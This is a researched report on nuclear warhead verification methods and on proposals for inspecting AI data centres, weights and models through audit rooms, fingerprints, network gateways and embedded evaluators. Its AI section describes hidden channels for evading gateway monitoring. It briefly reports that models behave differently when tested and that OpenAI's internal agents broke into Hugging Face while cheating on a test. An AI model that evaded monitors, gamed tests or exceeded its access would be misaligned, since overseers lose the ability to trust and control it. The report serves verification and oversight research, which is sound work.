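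The warhead must then travel from the missile to the measuring site without anyone replacing it. Seals and joint guards could help, but the route passes through some of the host's most sensitive facilities. Vavrek and colleagues regard the origin of the template as an open question, because a full answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Warheads that are only in storage pose a further difficulty because inspectors cannot assume they are ready for use.

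### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to bring such measurements into international inspections. The aim was for the IAEA to monitor plutonium and other material that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes, even while it was still in classified form. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2016), the design had to protect classified information and comply with the NPT.

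The partners chose three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass. A high-resolution gamma detector would establish the first two. To estimate the mass, a second instrument would count neutrons that arrived almost together. Plutonium-240 nuclei often split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the number of these bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. The device can then use the proportion of plutonium-240 to calculate the total mass of plutonium. The host would consider this calculation highly sensitive, so all of it took place behind an information barrier. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, counts this method among the initiative's most important results.

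The partners also drafted a model verification agreement. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think it could still be the basis for agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-armed states. The initiative ended in 2002, after new leaders had taken office in both countries. Shea recalls that their administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

The United States paid for the AVNG measuring system, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory, built it and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and Macarthur, 2019, *AVNG*). American designers usually put their detectors in metal boxes that blocked radio signals, whereas the Russians built what was essentially a shielded room. The Russians also relied more on software to control access to information. The developers tested the complete system with Russian reference materials.

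The AVNG showed that laboratories in two rival countries could agree on a design and make it work. But the IAEA never used it to monitor the material it was designed for. The three attributes would also have been weak evidence that an object was a warhead, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the threshold would pass. That weakness mattered less for the initiative's purpose, which was to keep plutonium from returning to weapons.

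### The UK–Norway Initiative

Both states in the Trilateral Initiative had nuclear weapons. In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study whether a country without such weapons could help verify the dismantlement of a warhead. Norway's participation added a restriction, because it could not be allowed to learn anything that would help a state build a bomb.

In the two countries' first exercises, held in Norway in 2008 and 2009, Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain played an inspecting state without nuclear weapons, so the exercises could not expose British secrets. The teams first field-tested two jointly designed information barriers during the second exercise, in June 2009, according to the UK government (2010).

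The harder exercise took place in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This time Britain played the host, Torland, and the Norwegian inspectors represented Luvania. The inspectors had to learn how a storage building worked, examine a container and plan how to seal it and measure what was inside. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer information.

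*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors left without a complete picture of the building or a suitable inspection plan. The hosts provided no plans of the building and described it ambiguously, which caused misunderstandings about its purpose. The inspectors could not identify possible routes for removing material. Because the hosts would not discuss how the container was made, the inspectors could not judge whether the seals or the radiation detector would work on it. Rules on explosives and fire reduced the inspectors' time and limited communication within the team.

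The visit failed mainly because of the restrictions around the measurement rather than a faulty detector. Even a perfect information barrier gives little assurance if inspectors cannot rule out a second radiation source hidden behind the wall. The two governments concluded that hosts and inspectors needed to hold detailed discussions and agree on clear definitions and procedures well before a visit, and that inspectors would probably need more than one visit. They also suggested that a host might disclose some classified information to inspectors, such as details of a building's security system, and then change its security arrangements to compensate.

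Meanwhile, the technical teams built a light, battery-powered information barrier from commercially available parts. It tested only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. In 2012 they tried it on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, while Euratom inspectors watched. They then improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples.

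The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two countries still had to work out how to interpret a "pass" or "fail" when the object and its surroundings were unfamiliar. At a 2011 workshop in London, experts from 12 other non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States had agreed that verification technology needed "major development" before all parties could trust it.

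### Preloaded detectors

An information barrier must measure sensitive design information before hiding it from inspectors. The Princeton group proposed a measurement in which the detectors never hold that information by itself. The idea came from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their 2012 paper, Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Within each pair, both buckets hold the same large, random number of marbles. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, and Bob has learned nothing about what it was.

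For warheads, the group uses detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors contain no electronics that the host could rig or the inspector could use to spy. The bubbles last, so the host can give the detectors a starting count by exposing them to neutrons before the inspection. During the inspection, a neutron source sends a beam through the warhead onto the detectors.

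Suppose the two sides agree that each detector should show a total of 5,000 bubbles, the number it would record if nothing stood in the way of the beam. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 1,800 bubbles. The host privately preloads that detector with the complement, 3,200:

3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000

If the host presents a fake that lets through enough neutrons for 2,300, the total is different:

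3,200 + 2,300 = 5,500

Random variation in a count of 5,000 has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. The fake's count is therefore about seven standard deviations too high, which chance could not plausibly explain. A genuine warhead gives about 5,000 at every position, so the inspector sees a flat image with no trace of the design.

The random variation must not reveal the secret either. If the host could put exactly 3,200 bubbles in the detector every time, only the warhead's contribution would vary, with a standard deviation of √1,800, or 42. An inspector who saw enough results could calculate the 1,800 from the 42. But the host makes the preload with neutrons, so its bubble count also varies at random. Together, the two variations give a standard deviation of √5,000, or 71, whatever the warhead contributes.

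A cheating host could prepare a preload of 2,700 to fit the fake. To guard against this, the inspector decides at random which preload goes with the reference warhead and which with the test item. If this reverses the pairing the host planned, the reference total is 2,700 + 1,800 = 4,500 and the fake's is 5,500, so both fail. The host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3 percent chance of escaping it in all five rounds (0.5⁵). *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95 percent.

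Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a count of 4,500 reveals something about the difference between the two objects. An honest mistake could do the same if workers placed a genuine warhead slightly out of line, since the image might show its outline. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors on film that nobody develops at first. The host could examine the detectors privately and release them if they showed nothing sensitive. The inspector could then compare the detectors with the photographs to check that the host had not changed them.

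### Neutron experiments

The Princeton group first tested the idea in simulations. In one, a host removed 543 grams of tungsten, 7 percent of the total, from one of the test object's rings, and the change appeared in the image. Another simulation replaced weapons-grade plutonium with plutonium containing only 81.2 percent plutonium-239. To detect the substitution, the group used neutrons too slow to register in the detectors but fast enough to split plutonium nuclei, so the detectors recorded only the faster neutrons from fission.

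For the experiment in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) arranged 5 cm cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium cover and placed seven preloaded detectors behind them. Each exposure to the neutron beam lasted about four minutes, and ten exposures gave a total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

The genuine arrangement produced a flat result, as the theory predicted. The experimenters then tried four fakes:

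- They swapped the left and right sides of the pattern, and the difference was easy to see.
- They added a steel cube, which the detectors clearly registered.
- They removed a steel cube, with the same result.
- They replaced one steel cube with aluminium, which gave a much weaker signal. A genuine object would produce a difference that large about 1.3 percent of the time.

The last result shows the limits of a count of 1,200. At that count, a 10 percent difference would be about 3.5 standard deviations from the expected total, compared with 7 for a count of 5,000. Uncertainty in calibrating the detectors and in measuring the reference added more noise. More exposures would help, but each takes time, and a treaty could require inspectors to check thousands of warheads from several angles.

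Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose there is one genuine reference warhead and the host presents nine fakes, with nine preloads made to fit them. The only genuine preload ends up with the reference by chance one time in ten. Otherwise, assume that the measurement misses the mismatch 10 percent of the time. The host's chance of escaping detection is:

1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 19 percent

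If the two sides repeat the whole test once with a new random assignment, the chance falls to about 4 percent.

Vavrek and colleagues also objected that a radiograph made with fast neutrons cannot reliably distinguish isotopes, or sometimes even elements, so a host might build a fake from materials that stop neutrons equally well. The slower neutrons in the Princeton simulations could reduce this weakness, but the 2016 experiment did not test them.

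Peter Marleau of Sandia was more concerned that the host controlled the preloads and detectors, which could make the result hard for inspectors to trust. *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* (2017) describes his alternative, CONFIDANTE. A single neutron detector sits inside a rotating cylinder with holes in it, between the reference and the test item. The pattern of holes on one half of the cylinder is the inverse of the pattern on the other half. If the two objects are identical, their signals cancel and the detector records a steady rate. Nothing is preloaded, so the inspector can operate the detector and watch the data as they arrive.

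Marleau's team tested the device at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide. Their signals cancelled, while those of two different objects did not. The test used real nuclear materials, unlike Princeton's metal cubes, but not warheads. Vavrek and colleagues noted that Sandia had not shown that its method would detect a fake containing a neutron source of similar shape and strength. As with Princeton's method, a slight misalignment could reveal an object's outline. Sandia proposed reducing the data to a single number from which the inspector could tell whether the rate was steady without learning anything about the object's shape.

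### Encrypting the signal with metal

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT, proposes another method. It uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which an atomic nucleus absorbs gamma rays at specific energies and then re-emits them. These energies differ from one isotope to another.

A beam of gamma rays with a wide range of energies passes through the warhead. Any uranium-235 in the warhead absorbs some of the gamma rays at particular energies. The rest of the beam hits a foil containing the same isotopes as the warhead, and shielded detectors measure what the foil emits. The more uranium-235 the warhead contains, the weaker the foil's signal at those energies. But the signal also depends on the foil's thickness, which only the host knows. If the foil stays the same, the inspector can compare the signals from the reference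 and the test item, but cannot easily calculate how much uranium either contains.

Vavrek and colleagues tested the principle on stand-ins for warheads. Their "genuine" object was a stack of depleted uranium plates 3.2 mm thick between layers of plastic, which represented explosives. The fake contained lead instead of uranium, with the weight per unit area matched to within 1 percent. The two would probably have looked the same on an ordinary radiograph.

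Each measurement took about an hour. With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, the method caught all four fakes:

| Test object | Difference from the genuine object, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Genuine object, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| Lead instead of uranium, first measurement | 7.9 |
| Lead instead of uranium, second measurement | 9.8 |
| Thicker object, all uranium replaced | 10.7 |
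| Thicker object, half the uranium replaced | 4.6 |

Real warheads are thicker, and their most important isotopes give signals two to five times weaker. The team estimated that the same apparatus would need about two hours for a thin uranium warhead but more than a year of continuous operation for the most difficult plutonium design. A dedicated facility with a beam 200 times stronger and 30 detectors instead of three could measure a thick uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes and that plutonium design in about five hours. The team estimated that it would cost about $5 million, but nobody had built such a facility, so these figures are projections.

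The MIT method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because inspectors see a spectrum instead of a flat image. By comparing several of uranium's energies, they might work out both the foil's thickness and the warhead's contents. To prevent this, the team proposed letting the host put extra plates of warhead material in the beam, so that inspectors could calculate only the combined amount. If the total were 6 kg, for example, the warhead might contain any amount up to 6 kg.

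*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment that uses the same principle with neutrons instead of gamma rays. It estimates that 1 to 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium in the host's filter would be enough to keep inspectors from inferring anything useful about the warhead.

Sandia has considered a simpler kind of masking for TRIS. In *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates*, Hamel (2019) suggested that the host could place other radioactive sources near the warhead and a closed box of absorbing material in front of the detector, so that TRIS would record only the disguised spectrum. The host would have to use the same sources and box every time, and inspectors would need to check that the sources did not overwhelm the warhead's radiation. Hamel offered this as a concept and had not yet tested whether TRIS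 could still recognise a genuine item.

### Templates on punched cards

In 2020 Glaser and colleagues returned to templates and proposed storing them on punched cards, which inspectors could check more easily than a memory chip. They demonstrated the method on a 4.5 kg plutonium ball, using their 6502-based device. The device divided the ball's gamma spectrum into 12 equal bins and collected 262,144 counts. Collecting that many would take two to three minutes.

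In private, the host punches the 12 secret numbers and some random extra digits into a card. At the first inspection, the device reads the card and displays its hash. The inspector writes down the hash and can later use it to confirm that the host is using the same card. The extra digits keep the inspector from guessing likely spectra and calculating their hashes until one matches. The two sides accept the card only after a trusted reference warhead passes the test.

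The plutonium ball matched its template in all 100 repeated measurements. At the matching threshold the group chose, a valid item should fail by chance about once in 1,000 tests, although differences between real warheads of the same type would raise that rate.

The host can also reveal part of the template by covering the card with a mask that has holes in agreed places. One mask might show that certain bins contained fewer than 8,192 counts, which would limit how much plutonium could be present. Another might reveal the bin dominated by the device's own thorium source, so that inspectors could check the calibration. If relations improved, the host could switch to a mask that showed more, without making a new template. A fully public template would need no information barrier, but the paper does not claim that nuclear-armed states are likely to accept such a template.

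### How close these methods are to use

No arms control treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge measurement to confirm a warhead. Russian engineers completed the AVNG, British and Norwegian scientists tested their own device on plutonium, and the newer physical methods have worked on plutonium samples or harmless substitutes. Vavrek and colleagues wrote that nuclear weapons laboratories would have to assess any method before a treaty could adopt it, because universities cannot work with real warhead designs.

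Later work has not removed the obstacles. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) notes that researchers still had no fully worked-out method that was best at both confirming warheads and protecting secrets. In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues used machine learning to recognise weapons-grade material with common gamma detectors and reported over 90 percent accuracy. At 90 percent, a device would misidentify about 100 of every 1,000 objects, too many for a treaty without repeated or additional tests. The team still considered the main difficulty to be building a barrier that inspectors could authenticate.

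*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) also addresses how states could exchange information about their arsenals, which remains an area of research. Such exchanges matter because even a perfect measurement confirms only the warheads the host presents and cannot show that the host's declaration is complete.

Political demand for these devices has weakened while the technology has improved. New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026, according to a campaign notice on *Warhead Confirmation & Radiation Measurements*, a resource page from the American non-profit NTI. That treaty would not have required the devices anyway. In April 2026, VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* described an exercise in which participants practised negotiating warhead verification, including how to balance confidence against intrusive inspections.

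## Proposals for inspecting AI data centres and model weights

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips. By contrast, someone who stole a warhead's design would still need plutonium and a factory to build the weapon. No treaty yet provides for AI inspections, but researchers have been adapting arms-control methods for them. In 2026, some AI companies agreed to admit outside evaluators.

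### What inspectors would need to establish

Suppose two states agree to test every powerful model before its release and to train none above a certain size. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how to check rules like these for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would need to answer four questions:

- Did the developer train and run the model it declared?
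- Are the test results genuine, and do they apply to the model in public use?
- Does the declared work account for all the computing in known data centres?
- Does the state have other data centres that it has not declared?

Inspectors of AI data centres, like nuclear inspectors, would have to check that a declaration is both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A state could probably evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them.

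### What the developer wants to protect

Developers want to protect their weights, source code, training methods and customers' data, and governments have secrets in the same buildings. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who studied its network and workload could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

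Weights are particularly hard to protect because one copied file gives away the whole secret. A large model might take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Stocktaking can reveal the theft of a uranium cylinder, but not the copying of a file, because the original stays in place. The developer also cannot get the secret back.

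Model weights are far too large to fit in a few thousand characters, so a developer can protect them by limiting inspectors to taking out that much text. The limit does not protect a training method, which an engineer might be able to explain in a paragraph.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that inspectors' equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it uncertain whether anyone can do this for large AI clusters when the other side is a state.

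### Four designs and their arms-control counterparts

| Design | Counterpart | What inspectors must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared clusters with agreed inspection points | Facility attachment | The state has declared all its chips | Inspectors near the machines will not take data |
| Sealed audit room | Information barrier | The computer runs the agreed test on the right model | Only the agreed answers leave the room |
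| Fingerprint of the weights | Warhead template | The deployed machine reports its own fingerprint honestly | Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint |
| Recorded network traffic | The "mailbox" proposed for centrifuge plants | Data cannot leave the building another way | The facility that checks the records keeps them secret |

### Counting chips and computing time

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. These inspections could start immediately if states allowed them, because they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres.

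In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement of this kind for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States and want to postpone AI that is much smarter than people until developers can build it safely. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would allow groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in these facilities, and challenge inspections would help find undeclared facilities.

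If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but only 18 days to reach 10²², the level at which a run needs approval. If a state could link 100 such groups efficiently, it could complete a prohibited run in 18 days. The limit of 16 chips therefore works only if inspectors can find most of the small groups or linking them remains inefficient.

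Inside a monitored facility, inspectors could account for chip-hours as the IAEA accounts for uranium. A prohibited run takes this many:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, so the run would use about 1 percent of them. Chips sitting idle or waiting for data could easily account for that much. The IAEA has the same difficulty with material balances at large fuel plants.

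Inspectors could check a developer's declarations by re-running a sample of the declared work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that requires no access to code. Chips within a group of, for example, 128 could exchange data freely, but the group would have only a slow connection to the outside. The connection could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

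*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep usable billing records. In cooperative data centres, software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

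*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI. It rates the feasibility of a confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware as low for now, because no international body can demand one.

### Sealed audit rooms

A sealed audit room would let evaluators test a model on the developer's premises without seeing its weights. An inspection might work as follows:

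1. The developer loads the model onto a computer with no outside connection, in a room that both sides guard.
2. The evaluators supply a test program, and both sides check and approve it.
3. The computer runs the test and releases only the agreed answer, such as a score or "pass".
4. Both sides watch the developer erase the computer's memory.

The approval in step 2 protects the developer, because a dishonest evaluator could write a program that disguised pieces of the weights as test results. The agreed answer format limits how much such a program could leak. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry at most 1,000 bits, whereas a 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion. Evaluators can learn much more if they may take away full transcripts of the model's answers, and a competitor could use those transcripts to train an imitation.

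Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature. In 2024 the two researchers expected minimal versions of these tests to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

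A rigged chip could fake the result, as it could in an information barrier for warheads. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides physically secure, but these would still have to be built. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, under which tampering with the equipment may be possible but must leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

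A test in a sealed room is of little use if the developer then releases a different model. A cryptographic hash of the weights could be used to check that the released model is the one that was tested. The warhead-measuring device TRIS calculates a similar hash from its software.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each, stored in a 1-terabyte file. The developer calculates a 256-bit fingerprint of the file and gives it to the evaluators before testing. In the sealed room, the computer recalculates the fingerprint from the file it has loaded, confirms the match and runs the tests. Three months later, the evaluators choose one of the developer's servers at random. A protected processor in the server calculates the fingerprint of the weights in use and reports "match" or "no match".

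Matching fingerprints show that the tested file and the file on the server are identical. The evaluators never see the weights, and they cannot reconstruct a terabyte of weights from a 256-bit fingerprint. But if the weights have already leaked, anyone with a copy can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is genuine.

The method fails when the developer compresses the model, which companies often do to make it cheaper to run. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to 250 gigabytes and changes its fingerprint completely. The server then returns "no match", just as it would for a different model. Unlike a warhead template, which allows for small differences between genuine items, a cryptographic fingerprint matches only an identical file.

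The developer and evaluators could deal with compression in three ways:

- **Test the compressed file too.** The developer gives the evaluators a fingerprint for each version it plans to release. This is the most reliable solution, but every new version needs its own tests.
- **Repeat the compression in the sealed room.** The computer compresses the tested file with the developer's program and calculates the new fingerprint. This works only if the program produces exactly the same bits every time. It proves where the compressed file came from, but not that it behaves like the original.
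- **Compare answers.** Evaluators send the same random questions to both versions and allow small differences. A developer could exploit this tolerance. If it had altered the model to behave differently on one question in 100,000, then 10,000 random questions would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one of them.

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without altering the main weights file, for example by adding a small file of extra weights, editing the standing instructions or switching off a safety filter. The fingerprint therefore has to cover everything the server loads.

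Evaluators who check one server learn little about the others. If 20 of 1,000 servers run a different model and evaluators choose 50 at random, they have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. The same calculation applies to random selective access to buildings, but a developer can replace a file much faster than a host can move chemical shells, so evaluators would need to read the fingerprint before the developer could react.

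A perfect match proves that the two models are identical, but not that the tests were good. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as researchers at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research have observed.

### Recording everything that leaves a data centre

Fingerprints can also help inspectors check what a whole cluster has been doing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway device through which all of a data centre's outside connections would pass. It would work in five steps:

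1. The device overwrites technical fields in each packet of data that could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random numbers, the developer and the inspectors each contribute to them, so neither side controls the result.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can send a code through their timing.
3. It calculates fingerprints of the packets' contents and sends only these to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the developer a copy, which the developer can check for leaks.
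4. The developer stores the original data.
5. The inspectors later pick fingerprints at random. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the model and checks that it produces the same output.

Each side supplies some of the parts and monitors the other side's parts through optical splitters, which rely on the physics of light instead of a chip. The two sides therefore do not have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues consider this important because no single inspection method can guarantee that a capable state has not tampered with a chip during design or manufacture.

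If the developer has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks have this chance of finding at least one false record:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 96 percent

For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the developer would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives would cost less than 1 percent as much as the data centre. Compression and better packaging could greatly reduce the volume.

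The fingerprints could reveal customers' data if each one covered too little text. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. An inspector could calculate the fingerprint of every token in advance and use the list to identify any token that was fingerprinted on its own. With one specialised chip, an inspector might be able to guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. The team therefore suggests sending at least ten tokens at a time or calculating each fingerprint from many packets.

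The developer could still smuggle some information past the device. The estimates below are worst cases for a cluster of 200,000 chips.

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Small choices in the wording of the model's answers | 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
| Faked hardware failures, timed to carry a message | About 1 kilobit a day | About 18 million years |

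The wording channel is a serious weakness. Chips can round numbers slightly differently between runs, so the secure facility has to accept small deviations when it re-runs the model. A developer could hide about 0.1 bits in each token within this tolerance. Software that produces exactly the same output every time would largely close the channel. The Chinese company DeepSeek published components for such software in April 2026.

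The gateway also does not stop a hidden training run inside the data centre. It only makes the results harder to send out through the cables, so guards would still have to stop anyone from leaving with a storage drive. The team hopes to detect hidden work with further taps between the chips.

Cankaya and colleagues call the proposal conceptual. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, which is roughly 8,000 times too slow for the 100,000-chip cluster. But other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges already use similar network taps. Cankaya's team thinks a small group of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

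### What outside evaluators can see now

Companies have given outsiders much less access than these designs provide for. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo objects that a model can do harm earlier, while the company is using it internally. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

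In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of audit. They recommended Level 1, which matches the best existing practice, as the minimum for developers of the most capable models. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation as well as its models. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper described Levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

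They also suggested ways to protect secrets during an audit. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, much as a chemical weapons inspection team may send one member into a sensitive room. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for those auditors and give them a summary, but they would then have to trust the system.

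In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside audits.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for funding, access and reporting were still unsettled. It was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would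 use their own money.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from that announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from two of the assessors, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

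| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
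| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of unfinished models. Apollo can send questions to these versions without having a copy of the weights. Goodfire's work goes deeper by analysing the models' internals.

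OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

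Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to do this voluntarily, but agreed that it had not kept the September pledge.

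The limits on conversations matter because interviews and whistleblowing are among the few verification methods that are ready to use. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whichever account is right, other employees may become more cautious about speaking to assessors.

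Apollo secured the right to say publicly what it could not examine and how any redactions affect its conclusions. The final report on a challenge inspection has a similar role, but it goes to governments that can act on it, while Apollo depends mainly on public pressure. Apollo's four-month assessment cannot finish before March 2027, so in December 2026 it was too early to judge whether the access was sufficient.

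### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

Altman and others have suggested an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues that computing is easier to monitor than nuclear technology because its supply chain is narrow. The most advanced chips depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and one maker of chipmaking machines, ASML in the Netherlands. A trusted inspectorate could check that chips stayed where they were supposed to be and that nobody carried model weights out on a portable drive. It could also assure each rival state that the others were taking basic precautions.

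Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, prefer the OPCW as an institutional model, especially because of how it involves industry. They examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time, and bilateral treaties 5 percent of the time. These figures reflect what governments chose rather than what worked best, but they suggest that an agreement between only the United States and China would be more likely to rely on the two countries' own inspectors.

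One objection is that AI changes too fast for a treaty to keep up. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that its capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the OPCW's procedures from 1997 still largely work. The IAEA took six years after the 1991 Gulf War to adopt the Additional Protocol, which is as long as 3 to 12 such cycles. Brundage adds that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or seconds.

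Daley replies that states could test and revise the monitoring methods in short cycles, starting before they have agreed on a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change its training limits after it took effect. Large training runs also need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which inspectors can look for. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing, and some models give better answers when run for longer, without new training. Flexible rules therefore help only if governments can agree on revisions quickly.

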